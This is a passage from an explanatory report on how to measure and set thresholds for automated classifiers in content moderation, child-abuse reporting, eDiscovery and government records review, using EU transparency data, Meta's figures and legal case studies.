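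A sound estimate of recall also requires a lot of labelling. If one post in a thousand is illegal, a team has to label about 100,000 random posts to find 100 illegal ones. Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, in which the team groups posts by classifier score, labels a larger share of the high-scoring ones, and weights the results to represent the whole platform. This greatly reduces the labelling but leaves some uncertainty about the low-scoring posts. If the team labels 2,000 posts from a low-scoring group of 990,000 and finds nothing illegal, the usual statistical rule of thumb is that the group could still contain nearly 1,500 illegal posts.

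The AI Act uses "accuracy" more loosely. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level" of it, and the Commission has told the European standards bodies that the word refers to a system's ability to do its task. Providers choose and justify the metrics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming standards to prescribe procedures and let providers make the value judgments, such as whether a missed melanoma is worse than a false alarm.

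### The harmonised reports of 2026

Platforms first used the new template for reports covering July to December 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the reports of the eight largest social media platforms in the EU, including the accuracy, precision and recall each platform gave for its automated tools.

The three figures contain more information than they seem to. If a share *v* of the tested items broke the rules, the tool's misses make up *v* × (1 − recall) of all items, and its false positives make up *v* × recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision. Together these are all the errors, or 1 − accuracy, so anyone can solve for *v*. The last column does this:

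| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that broke the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
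| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | About 75% |
| YouTube | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | About 1% |
| YouTube (adverts) | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | About 59% |

These shares are rough, because platforms may have averaged over several tools or countries. That might explain Snapchat, whose precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least 0.89 on any single set of posts. Still, the shares differ enormously between platforms. Fewer than three-quarters of all posts on X break its rules, so X presumably tested its tools on posts already flagged as suspicious. A recall of 0.99 on such a collection doesn't count violations that were never flagged. Facebook's recall was only 0.52, but Facebook seems to have tested on something much closer to an ordinary feed, so its figure may be more realistic.

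YouTube's recall of 0.0015 means its tools caught 15 of every 10,000 violations. On the same figures, a tool that flagged nothing would also have scored 0.9892 for accuracy. YouTube reported about 30 million actions on its own initiative under its house rules in those six months. If automated tools took all of them with the stated precision, a recall of 0.0015 would mean roughly 17 billion violations on the platform, which is hard to believe. YouTube was probably measuring something narrower.

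Trujillo and colleagues also found many gaps in the reports. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke the figures down by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The reports also conflict with the EU's Transparency Database, to which platforms must send a record of each moderation decision. YouTube reported 30 million actions, but the database contains about 170,000. X reported 388,095 actions that followed users' notices of illegal content, but none are recorded that way in the database. Without a reliable count of removals, it is difficult to estimate from an error rate how many people were affected.

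Most of these figures don't measure legal accuracy, because nearly all the actions that platforms take on their own initiative are based on their terms and conditions. Snapchat was the only platform that systematically recorded when a post broke both its rules and the law, and it did so for 28.9% of its own-initiative actions. The European Commission says the new format makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. Comparing error rates will require agreement on what to test and whose answer counts as correct.

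### Meta's "less than 0.1%"

Meta's error rate looks tiny when measured as a share of all content. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (December 2025), people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. Meta removed less than 1% of that content for breaking its rules, and less than 0.1% of it by mistake.

Meta's "less than 0.1%" figure for wrong removals is a share of everything people posted, most of which Meta never had reason to remove. Suppose people posted 200 billion items and Meta removed 800 million, 80 million of them wrongly. The wrong removals are 0.04% of everything posted and 10% of everything removed. If a much worse system removed 300 million items and was wrong about half of them, its mistakes would be 0.075% of everything posted, so Meta could still report "less than 0.1%".

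Meta gave a more useful number in the same paragraph. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. For the first half of 2026, Meta reports precision of around 91% and 92%, respectively. The 0.1% figure gives users a rough idea of how likely Meta is to remove an ordinary post by mistake. But it is an average, and someone who posts pictures of mastectomy scars runs a much higher risk than someone who posts pictures of food. It is also too imprecise to track changes. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. In the first example above, even a doubling that lasted the whole quarter would only raise the share from 0.04% to 0.08%, which is still "less than 0.1%".

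Even precision figures vary with the method. In the harmonised EU report, Instagram's precision was 0.97, meaning 3% of removals were wrong, compared with up to 13% in Meta's own report for an overlapping period. A journalist could quote either figure as Instagram's error rate, but the two don't necessarily contradict each other, because the EU figure covers only automated tools and Meta's covers most enforcement worldwide.

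Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company estimates precision, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct. Reviewers label a sample of the content Meta acted on, sometimes with two people per item and a third to break ties, and Meta publishes the result as a 95% confidence interval. (The page's worked example has "incorrectly" where it must mean "correctly", which turns 98% precision into 2%.) The interval accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers applying the rules differently from one quarter to the next, which can matter more. When Meta changed its reviewers' training and workflows in late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributes to the new labelling. Reviewers also label against Meta's own policies rather than the law, so removing a legal post that breaks those policies counts as correct.

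## Setting the threshold when errors have unequal costs

By Meta's own figures, roughly one in ten of its removals is a mistake. Whether that is too many depends on how bad a wrongful removal is compared with leaving a violating post online. Every team makes that judgment, knowingly or not, when it picks the score above which its pipeline acts.

### The formula

Suppose a post has probability *p* of being illegal. If the platform removes it, there is a 1 − *p* chance that it was lawful, so the expected cost of removal is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. If the platform leaves it up, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. Removal is the cheaper choice when

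(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If missing an illegal post is nine times as bad as removing a lawful one, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1, and the platform should remove many posts that are probably lawful. If wrongful removal is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. Only the ratio matters, so the platform doesn't have to value either error in euros.

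The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how a threshold weighs the two kinds of error. The invented platform that received the "vermin" comment removed posts automatically above 0.95. Whoever chose that number was treating a wrongful removal as 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 times as bad as a missed illegal post, perhaps without realizing it. Lawyers have argued about such ratios for centuries. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer, which gives a threshold of 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.91. John Kaplan's *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968) works through this reasoning for criminal trials.

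Each action needs its own threshold because errors do different amounts of harm. Hiding a lawful post behind a warning screen does less harm than deleting it, so a platform can hide a post at a lower probability that it is unlawful. Sending a post to a moderator mostly takes up the moderator's time.

The probability also has to be for the category that triggers the action. If a platform suspends users for manifestly illegal content but takes *p* from a model trained on "illegal" labels, *p* will be too high and the platform will suspend too many users.

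### When a score is not a probability

The formula needs a probability, but a classifier's score often isn't one. Scores are calibrated if they match the share of posts that are actually illegal, so that about 80% of the posts scoring 0.8 are illegal. A team can check this by having lawyers label posts from each band of scores. If the lawyers label 200 posts that scored around 0.8 and find 60 illegal, a score of 0.8 means a probability of about 0.3. A team that set its threshold at 0.5 is then deleting posts with scores around 0.8 that are more likely lawful than not.

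This is fairly easy to fix if there are enough labels. The team can convert each score into the share of labeled posts with that score that were illegal, or it can move the cut-off. A language model that only answers "yes" or "no" gives no score. The team could ask it several times and count the "yes" answers, but would have to check those counts against labels too.

Calibration also depends on the base rate, so it can fail when a team moves a classifier without changing a line of code. Take a classifier that is well calibrated on reported posts, of which 10% are illegal. The odds that a reported post is illegal are 1 to 9. If the team points the classifier at all new uploads, of which 0.1% are illegal, the odds drop to 1 to 999, which is 111 times lower. A score of 0.8 used to mean odds of 4 to 1. It now means odds of 4 to 111, or a probability of about 3.5%. (This assumes that illegal and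 lawful posts each look the same in both places, which is only roughly true.)

A classifier can also be calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for one language. If it scores lawful Arabic comments too high and lawful German ones too low, a single threshold removes lawful Arabic comments more often than lawful German ones, and the average figures won't show the difference.

### A thousand illegal posts in a million

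Precision falls when illegal posts are rare. If 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 posts are illegal, a classifier with 90% recall that wrongly flags 1% of lawful posts removes 900 illegal posts and 9,990 lawful ones, so its precision is about 8%.

With the same recall, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise precision to 47%, and a rate of 0.01% to 90%. But raising the threshold to reach those rates would also lower recall. The table gives invented but plausible figures for one classifier at three thresholds, with total costs under both ratios from the formula.

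| Setting | Illegal posts removed | Illegal posts missed | Lawful posts removed | Precision | Total cost if a miss costs 9 and a wrongful removal 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 1 and a wrongful removal 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low threshold | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% | 10,890 | 90,010 |
| Medium threshold | 700 | 300 | 999 | 41% | 3,699 | 9,291 |
| High threshold | 400 | 600 | 100 | 80% | 5,500 | 1,500 |
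| No automatic removal | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | – | 9,000 | 1,000 |

The low threshold does worse than removing nothing, even when a miss counts as nine times as bad as a wrongful removal. With the costs reversed, none of the three thresholds does better than removing nothing, so the team should raise the threshold further or give up automatic removal.

The low setting's precision of 8% is also inconsistent with calibrated scores and a threshold of 0.1. With both, every removed post would have at least a 10% chance of being illegal, so precision couldn't be below 10%. Either the scores are miscalibrated or the threshold is lower than the team believes. Any team that knows its precision and threshold can run this check.

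Real base rates vary widely. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated the illegal share of comments on Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*. They used data that a think tank, the Future of Free Speech, collected over two weeks in the summer of 2023. Their estimates range from 0.002% on German Facebook pages to 0.9% on French YouTube channels. The classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 45% on those French comments and 0.2% on the German ones. Truong and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound, but they counted only illegal comments that had disappeared, so any that stayed online would raise the true share.

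A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once, which moving the threshold can't do. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that newer systems caught more than twice as much violating sexual solicitation as people did, while cutting the rate of mistakes by over 60%. Meta doesn't give the underlying counts, so it's hard to judge the result in absolute terms. Still, a gain of that size would help users more than choosing between thresholds of 0.85 and 0.9.

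### Whose costs go in

A person whose lawful post is wrongly removed can lose income, or lose an audience when it mattered, while the platform has an annoyed user and perhaps a complaint to process. If an illegal post stays up, the people it attacks bear most of the harm, while the platform risks a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of an advertiser.

A platform that enters only its own costs can therefore reach a very different threshold from a legislator who counts everyone's costs. If a missed post costs the platform €50 on average and a wrongful removal costs it €0.50, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.01. A legislator who thought the two errors equally bad would choose 0.5.

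The costs of errors also vary from case to case, and a single average cost for false positives hides the severe ones. In August 2022 *The New York Times* reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google didn't restore the account, so he lost his email, his phone number and years of family photographs.

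Removal time matters as well. Truong and colleagues measured how long content had been online in half a million records of removals for illegality in 2024 from the EU's Transparency Database. The delays ranged from days to weeks, with some up to a year. They then simulated the spread of illegal posts on a network of about 10,000 accounts. Removal within hours greatly reduced the number of people who saw the posts, while removal after a couple of weeks made almost no difference. They assumed that illegal posts are as appealing as lawful ones, so the exact figures are doubtful, but the general pattern is believable.

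C_FN should therefore count only the harm that a removal can still prevent. That harm is small for a hateful comment everybody read last month, so a platform should require a higher probability before deleting it than before deleting one posted ten minutes ago. Pictures of abuse are an exception, because the person shown suffers every time somebody looks. But the case for speed is strongest when the platform has had the least time to find out what "them" refers to, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that faster removal may lower precision.

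### What each error costs under the law

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) was the best-known attempt to raise the penalty for missing illegal content. It applied in full from 2018 until the DSA replaced it in 2024. Large social networks had to remove manifestly unlawful content within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful content within seven days, and faced fines of up to €50 million. They faced no fine for removing lawful posts, so critics concluded that any sensible company would delete any post that drew a complaint.

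That argument is incomplete because a company weighs the expected fine, not the maximum. The German authorities could fine a network for systematic failures in its complaints procedure but not for a single wrong decision. The first large fine, €2 million against Facebook in 2019, was for incomplete reporting of complaints. A company that knew this would expect one missed post to cost it very little.

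France's Avia law, which parliament passed in May 2020, was much harsher. It gave platforms 24 hours after a notice to remove manifestly illegal hate speech and made each failure a criminal offence, with a fine of €250,000, or more for companies. The Constitutional Council struck this down on 18 June 2020, before it took effect. The Council objected that platforms had to judge legality without a court and in very little time, and that they could be punished for a first failure. It concluded that the law could only encourage platforms to remove reported content whether or not it was manifestly illegal. The threshold calculation gives the same result, because with C_FN that high and C_FP close to zero, the threshold falls almost to zero and the requirement that content be "manifestly" illegal no longer limits what platforms remove.

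The DSA drops the fixed deadlines and requires platforms to act "expeditiously" once they know of illegal content. It also penalizes careless removal, at least on paper. A platform can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for ignoring notices, but also for applying its own rules without due regard to freedom of expression, withholding its reasons or neglecting complaints. The consequences are still uneven for any single post, because a host that knowingly leaves an illegal post online can lose its protection from liability and be sued by the victim, while a host that deletes a lawful one usually faces only a complaint from its author. Germany's copyright rules are the clearest example of a legislator counteracting this imbalance, since they require the platform to keep a presumptively lawful video online while someone reviews it.

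American law on child abuse material has the most unequal penalties for missed and mistaken reports. Providers don't have to search for the material, but they must report any apparent material they learn of to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to police around the world. Since 2024, the largest services risk fines of up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report and up to $1 million for later ones. A provider that reports an innocent picture is immune from most lawsuits unless it acted with malice or recklessness. Most people would accept a low threshold here, because a missed report can allow a child's abuse to continue. But the immunity removes most of the legal reason to check a doubtful report before sending it.

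### Do platforms really remove too much?

The theory predicts that these incentives cause over-removal. Testing it is harder, because outsiders rarely see the posts that platforms delete.

In 2004 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, put a text from 1871, long out of copyright, online with ten hosting companies. It then complained to each company in the name of an invented society that claimed to own the rights. Seven of the ten took the text down. A small host earns a few euros a month from a customer and would pay far more for a lawyer, so removing the text was probably the rational choice.

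For large platforms, people often cite the comment data that Truong and colleagues used for their base rates:

| Country | Facebook comments that disappeared | Lawful share of those | YouTube comments that disappeared | Lawful share of those |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 0.6% | 99.7% | 11.5% | 98.9% |
| France | 1.2% | 92.1% | 7.2% | 87.5% |
| Sweden | 0.5% | 94.6% | 4.1% | 94.6% |

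About nine in ten or more of the vanished comments in the table were lawful, but they may have vanished for reasons unrelated to a fear of fines. The author may have regretted the comment, the owner of the page may have found it rude, or it may have broken the platform's own rules against spam. Comparing the countries is more useful, because only Germany had the NetzDG. German comments on Facebook disappeared half as often as French ones, but on YouTube they disappeared more often than in either of the other countries. The pages and channels also differed between countries, so this is weak evidence in both directions.

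In the first half of 2018, the period covered by the platforms' first NetzDG reports, Facebook removed 362 of 1,704 reported items (21%), YouTube removed 27%, and Twitter removed 11%. These rates don't look like the result of a policy of deleting everything. However, the reports don't show how many removals were wrong, and they leave out posts that the platforms had already deleted under their own rules.

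In *Combating Online Hate Speech* (2021), Raphaela Andres and Olga Slivko compared far-right Twitter users in Germany with those in Austria, which didn't yet have a law like Germany's NetzDG. After the NetzDG, German tweets about migration and religion became less hateful, but people didn't tweet less. If the law had caused mass deletion or frightened users into silence, the volume should have fallen. The study can't rule out wrongful removals of individual tweets, and Twitter was unusually reluctant to delete.

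The incentive is real, but for large platforms it seems weaker than the maximum fines suggest. Where a state requires automation, however, platforms can restrict a very large number of items. Meta says some countries require it to restrict content automatically and at scale. It restricted over 35 million items under local laws in the first half of 2025 and over 27 million in the second, and attributes the drop to slightly fewer automated blocks in Indonesia. It gives no error rate for these restrictions.

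### Meta's thresholds since October 2023

Meta made the best-documented changes in threshold for its own reasons, not in response to a new law. Hostile comments surged after the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta normally hid a comment when its software was 80% certain it was hostile. The company lowered the threshold to 40% for much of the Middle East, and later to 25% for the Palestinian territories.

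Under the formula, a threshold of 0.8 treats wrongly hiding a harmless comment as four times as bad as missing a hostile one, and a threshold of 0.25 treats it as a third as bad. This twelvefold change in the weight given to harmless comments applied most strongly to people living through a war.

Meta has a partial defence, because the base rate had also changed. If hostile comments rose from 2% to 10% of the total, then by the same arithmetic as before, a score of 0.4 that was calibrated before the surge would correspond to a probability of about 0.78 during it. The cut to 40% might therefore have kept the real standard almost unchanged. A score of 0.25 would correspond to only about 0.64, so the second cut would still have loosened the standard. This assumes that the scores were calibrated for Palestinian Arabic to begin with, which is doubtful, since an independent review of Meta's conduct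 during fighting in May 2021 had found errors in both directions.

Meta also lowered its thresholds for automatic removal, and the Oversight Board examined one resulting removal. Instagram's software deleted a video showing the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City, then rejected the user's appeal. Meta restored the video with a warning screen after the Board took the case. In December 2023 the Board found that the lower thresholds had made Meta more likely to remove lawful and newsworthy posts. Two months after the October 7 attack, Meta still hadn't raised them.

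In January 2025 Meta did the opposite everywhere. It said that its filters would need much higher confidence before removing a post, and that it would wait for user reports on less severe violations. Mark Zuckerberg called this a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff". The company estimated at the time that one or two in ten of its removals were mistakes.

Meta set out to reduce enforcement mistakes, and according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), it cut them by more than 75% in the United States. But a platform can make fewer mistakes simply by removing fewer posts. If 15% of removals were wrong before the change and 10% afterwards, mistakes would fall by a third at the same volume. To get a 75% cut, Meta would also have had to remove over 60% fewer posts. This estimate is rough because it mixes American and worldwide figures, but it suggests that most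 of the reduction came from removing less.

Prevalence, Meta's estimate of the share of content views that go to violating posts, shows the other side of the trade-off. For violent and graphic content on Facebook, it rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024, before the change, to 0.19–0.20% by the third quarter of 2025. It then fell to 0.15–0.16%, which Meta attributes to adjustments in its detection software, and rose again to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. On Instagram it rose from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% in the first half of 2026. Meta attributes the 2026 increases to real-world events, and changes in how reviewers label samples may explain part of the earlier increase.

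Prevalence of about 0.2% is still low, but it is roughly three times the level before the change. Social Media Today, a trade publication, complained that Meta was presenting this as a success although its systems could have caught much of the material. That criticism is fair, but someone who thinks wrongful removals are the worse error could be satisfied with the same numbers. Meta has at least published figures for both kinds of error, though not its thresholds.

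### Reports of child abuse that turn out not to be crimes

Nearly everyone agrees that failing to detect child abuse material is far worse than raising a false alarm. Meta states that Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent NCMEC over 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025. Over 2 million concerned shared photos and videos, and more than 660,000 concerned inappropriate contact with children.

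German figures give a rare look at how many reports sent to police are not criminally relevant. *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (Bundesministerium des Innern, 2025), a press release from the German interior ministry, counts 205,728 reports from NCMEC to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) in 2024. Of these, 106,353 were relevant under German criminal law, so about 48% were not. The share was similar in 2023, when 89,336 of roughly 180,000 reports were relevant (Bundestag, 2025). Meister's *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (2026) reports that over 500 were still arriving every day in June 2026 and that about half were not criminally relevant.

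Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party, calls these false reports. Some of them surely are, but a report can be correct under American law and still describe nothing punishable in Germany. American law covers sexually explicit images of anyone under 18. German law treats children under 14 and teenagers separately, and exempts some pictures that teenagers make consensually for their own use. Because the software applies the American category and German police judge the reports under German law, a 48% share of irrelevant reports can't be read as a 48% error rate for Meta's or Google's classifiers.

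If a missed case is nine times as bad as an irrelevant report, the threshold should be 0.1, and reports that are right half the time are well above it. Police time has little effect on this. At ten minutes each, sorting out the 99,375 irrelevant reports of 2024 would take about 16,600 hours, the work of nine or ten full-time employees. The loss of privacy is a stronger reason for a higher threshold, because many of these files are intimate pictures that teenagers took of themselves, and strangers at a company, a charity and a police force may all look at them.

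The formula assumes that reports don't affect one another, but when staff are short, an irrelevant report delays a relevant one. Its true cost then includes a share of the harm from a missed case, and that cost rises with the volume of reports. heise online's *Sexual abuse* says that the BKA passed on about 16,000 cases to state authorities from the 2024 reports, and that its officials were already overwhelmed. In the United States, a report that nobody at the company has checked can also mean more work for the investigator than one that somebody has, because a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Wilson* (2021) that police need a warrant to open a file that a provider's software has matched but no employee has viewed.

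The number of reports is also a poor measure of recall. In February 2026 a New Mexico jury heard that Meta was sending NCMEC an overwhelming number of tips while groomers could still reach children on its platform (Hughes, 2026, *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*). Both can be true, because software that is good at recognising known pictures may be poor at spotting an adult who is winning a child's trust.

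European law seems to have had little influence on the number of reports so far. A temporary EU exemption that let companies voluntarily scan private messages expired on 3 April 2026, and the BKA had warned of a drastic fall in reports. Meister found only a slight decline, and the BKA couldn't link it to the expiry. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had said they would keep scanning on other legal grounds.

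The police can also set a threshold too low. In 2025 the BKA urgently asked Flokinet, a hosting company, to remove two videos as child abuse material. Meister (2026), in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist*, identifies them as a film about the composer Hans Zimmer at work and a song by a Spanish opera singer. Both were lawful YouTube videos, and the Flokinet service that had once displayed them had been offline for half a year. The BKA explained that it automatically collects links from criminal platforms and asks hosts to delete the content, so a link only had to appear on such a platform to trigger a request. Flokinet objected within two hours on a Monday. The BKA withdrew the request on Thursday, after a journalist started asking questions.

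## Sorting cases for human review

Organisations use human reviewers to catch mistakes like the deletion request for the two Flokinet links. If a police officer had clicked on the links before the request went out, they would have found that the service no longer existed. Organisations rarely have enough reviewers to check every case, so software sorts the cases first.

In triage, a person makes the decision, but the classifier controls which cases that person sees, in what order and with what suggestion. The "vermin" comment was sent to moderators because it scored 0.81. At 0.58, it would have stayed online without review. Even at 0.81, it could go unread if the platform sorts its queue by score and moderators run out of time before reaching it.

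### The pile nobody reads

When a moderator rejects a flagged comment, the platform learns about a false positive, but it learns about an illegal comment that scored too low to be flagged only if a user complains. The people who run such a pipeline see false positives every day and missed comments hardly ever, so they can easily believe that it misses very little.

In 1985, David Blair and M.E. Maron published a test of a keyword search system that a company's lawyers had used on about 40,000 documents for a lawsuit. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron sampled documents that the searches hadn't returned and estimated that the lawyers had found about 20%.

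Lawyers can estimate how many relevant documents a review missed by reading a random sample of the unread ones. Suppose a company has 100,000 documents, and its lawyers read the 20,000 that the classifier ranks highest and find 4,000 relevant ones. They then draw 1,500 documents at random from the other 80,000 and find 15 relevant ones, or 1%. If that share holds across all the unread documents, about 800 of them are relevant. The review therefore found 4,000 of about 4,800 relevant documents, a recall of about 83%.

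Finding 15 missed documents in a sample of 1,500 is consistent with a true share of about 0.56% to 1.64%, or 450 to 1,300 missed documents and a recall of 75% to 90%. At a minute per document, reviewing the sample takes 25 hours. Rare categories need much larger samples.

In a cruder check, the team reads random documents from the whole collection until it has nine relevant ones, then sees whether the review finds all nine. A review with 70% recall would do so only 4% of the time (0.7⁹), so success supports a claim of at least 70% recall with 95% confidence. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) sets out this calculation and warns that a single labelling mistake among the nine has large consequences. If one document in 100 is relevant, the team has to read about 900 to find nine.

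Studies of triage software sometimes don't check the unread records either. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared four ways of choosing academic papers for a literature review, two by people and two by the language model GPT-5.4. All four kept between 42% and 45% of the records and found 82% to 83% of the eligible studies. But the researchers had verified eligibility only for records that passed the original review's first screening. An eligible study that the original screeners rejected doesn't count as missed, so true recall may be lower. The paper discloses this and calls its figures "operational" recall.

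### How courts came to accept incomplete searches

Litigators have the longest experience of sampling the documents that reviewers leave unread. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over documents that the other side asks for, and a large company may have millions to search. Since about 2010, lawyers have used software that learns from the documents they label and suggests which to read next, a method they call technology-assisted review.

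In February 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved computer-assisted document review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Two months later a Virginia judge let the defendants in *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation* use it with a target of 75% recall. A target below 100% was acceptable because American rules require a proportionate search, and because human reviewers also miss many relevant documents. The software had also done well in tests. In a 2009 trial on 569,034 emails, of which typically fewer than 1% were relevant to a request, results ranged from 67% precision with 87% recall to 88% precision with 69% recall.

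A 2018 antitrust case about chicken prices produced a more careful protocol. A lawyer relabels 3,000 documents without knowing where each came from: 500 that reviewers had called relevant, 500 that they had rejected, and 2,000 that the software had excluded from their review. The protocol treats recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not as proof of one. The sample of rejected documents is its best feature, because reviewers also miss relevant documents.

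A 2026 reanalysis showed how much those reviewers matter. The law firm Redgrave had compared two Relativity products on 45,004 documents about the opioid industry: a generative AI tool that labels documents according to written instructions, and an older tool that learns from reviewers' decisions. Redgrave reported recall of 88% for the generative tool and 64% for the older one. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found that the two processes weren't comparable, because junior lawyers had read the older tool's selections and could reject them, but nobody had filtered the generative tool's selections.

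| Who has the final say | Recall, older tool | Recall, generative tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Junior lawyers, who can reject what the software selects | 64% | 59.5% |
| The software | 97.2% | 88% |

Most of the generative tool's advantage disappears when both tools do the same job. The 97% is less impressive than it sounds, because the older tool had selected 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection. The table also shows a limit that people who propose human review as a safeguard often forget, which is that a reviewer who can only reject flagged cases cannot raise recall, though they may raise precision.

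Here the junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents a senior expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents the juniors had accepted. Cormack and Grossman don't treat either side as infallible, and they cite earlier studies in which professional reviewers agreed with one another just as little. Their own analysis has weaknesses too. It covers only one set of documents, and each recall figure could be off by about ten percentage points because the sample of 1,000 contained only 73 relevant documents. Cormack and Grossman also developed the learning methods that come out best in their paper.

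### Privileged and classified government records

The litigation methods look attractive to public agencies, which also have backlogs. The US Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold passages containing opinions or recommendations that officials wrote before a decision, under the deliberative process privilege. Staff look for these passages by hand.

Baron, Sayed and Oard (2020), in *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, tested whether a classifier could find passages covered by the deliberative process privilege under the Freedom of Information Act. They used files from the Clinton White House, mostly those of Elena Kagan, then a policy adviser. Two lawyers who were experts in the Act labelled the same 447 paragraphs. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.67 (kappa), but one marked 166 paragraphs as privileged and the other 229. Many of their disagreements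 were about talking points for officials' public appearances. Two federal judges had reached opposite conclusions in 2018 on whether the privilege covers these.

When Baron and colleagues trained and tested the classifiers on one official's files with one reviewer's labels, the best F1 scores ranged from about 70% to 83%. When they tested them on another official's files, the best scores fell to between 54% and 57%, although the same lawyer had labelled both sets. Flagging every paragraph as privileged would have scored 39% to 49%. After the researchers removed letterheads and signature blocks, which reviewers can identify without help, the classifiers did no better on another official's files than flagging every paragraph.

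The task was also easier than the legal one. Since 2016, an agency may withhold a passage only if it reasonably foresees that releasing it would cause harm. Baron and colleagues left out this part of the test because the harm depends on current events and agency policy, which the passage doesn't contain.

Language models have made little difference so far. Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, ran a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, on 4,502 sentences from the same collection. They chose a model that agencies can run on their own computers because agencies often can't send unreviewed records to an outside company. Given step-by-step instructions and examples of difficult sentences, the model reached a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.54. It would flag about 1,900 sentences and miss about 260 privileged ones among the other 2,600. A commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did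 about as well with a one-line question. Both models miss too many privileged sentences for a reviewer to skip the unflagged ones, but either could highlight passages for someone who reads everything. Larger models may do better.

The US State Department reported much better results for a related task, deciding which 25-year-old diplomatic cables it could declassify. In a pilot that began in 2022, it trained a model on its reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then applied it to cables from 1997. The department said the model matched the reviewers' decisions 97% to 99% of the time and could cut their reading by more than 60%. A good result is plausible because cables are uniform and the department had plenty of its own past decisions to train on.

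But the 97% accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the cables the reviewers released. Recall on the cables they held back would be more useful.

### Racial covenants and disability claims

Triage worked best in a search with a much clearer target. A 2021 California law requires counties to find and redact racial covenants, old clauses in property deeds that barred people of particular races from buying or occupying a home. The US Supreme Court made these clauses unenforceable in 1948, but they remain in the records. Santa Clara County alone has 84 million pages of records.

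In *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, Surani, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) trained an open language model to find the clauses and ran it on 5.2 million pages from 1907 to 1978. The run took six days and cost $258. On a test set of real deeds, the model had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.99. A keyword search had a false positive rate of 28.9%, partly because "white" can also be a surname or a street. The researchers estimate that the model saved 86,500 hours of reading, or about one minute per page. The county's lawyers still review each clause before the county redacts it.

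This task was easier than applying section 130 or the deliberative process privilege because the deed contains the words that settle the question, and lawyers hardly ever disagree about whether a clause excludes people by race. Errors also do little harm, since a wrong flag takes a few minutes of a lawyer's time and a missed clause has no legal force. The recall of 0.99 was measured on test deeds, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles types of wording missing from the test set.

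Disability is a much vaguer category, but the US Social Security Administration has used software to sort benefit claims for nearly twenty years. Its Quick Disability Determinations process scores each new claim and picks out those that are very likely to succeed and whose medical evidence is readily available. Examiners decide these claims first. The agency ran the process in New England before extending it nationwide, and reported an average decision time of 11 days there.

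This works because claims the software doesn't select go into the ordinary queue, where an examiner considers them. A seriously ill person whose claim the software misses therefore waits longer for a decision, which can matter a great deal, but can still receive the benefit. The software only has to identify some of the strong claims, so the agency can set the threshold high.

### Visas and product reviews

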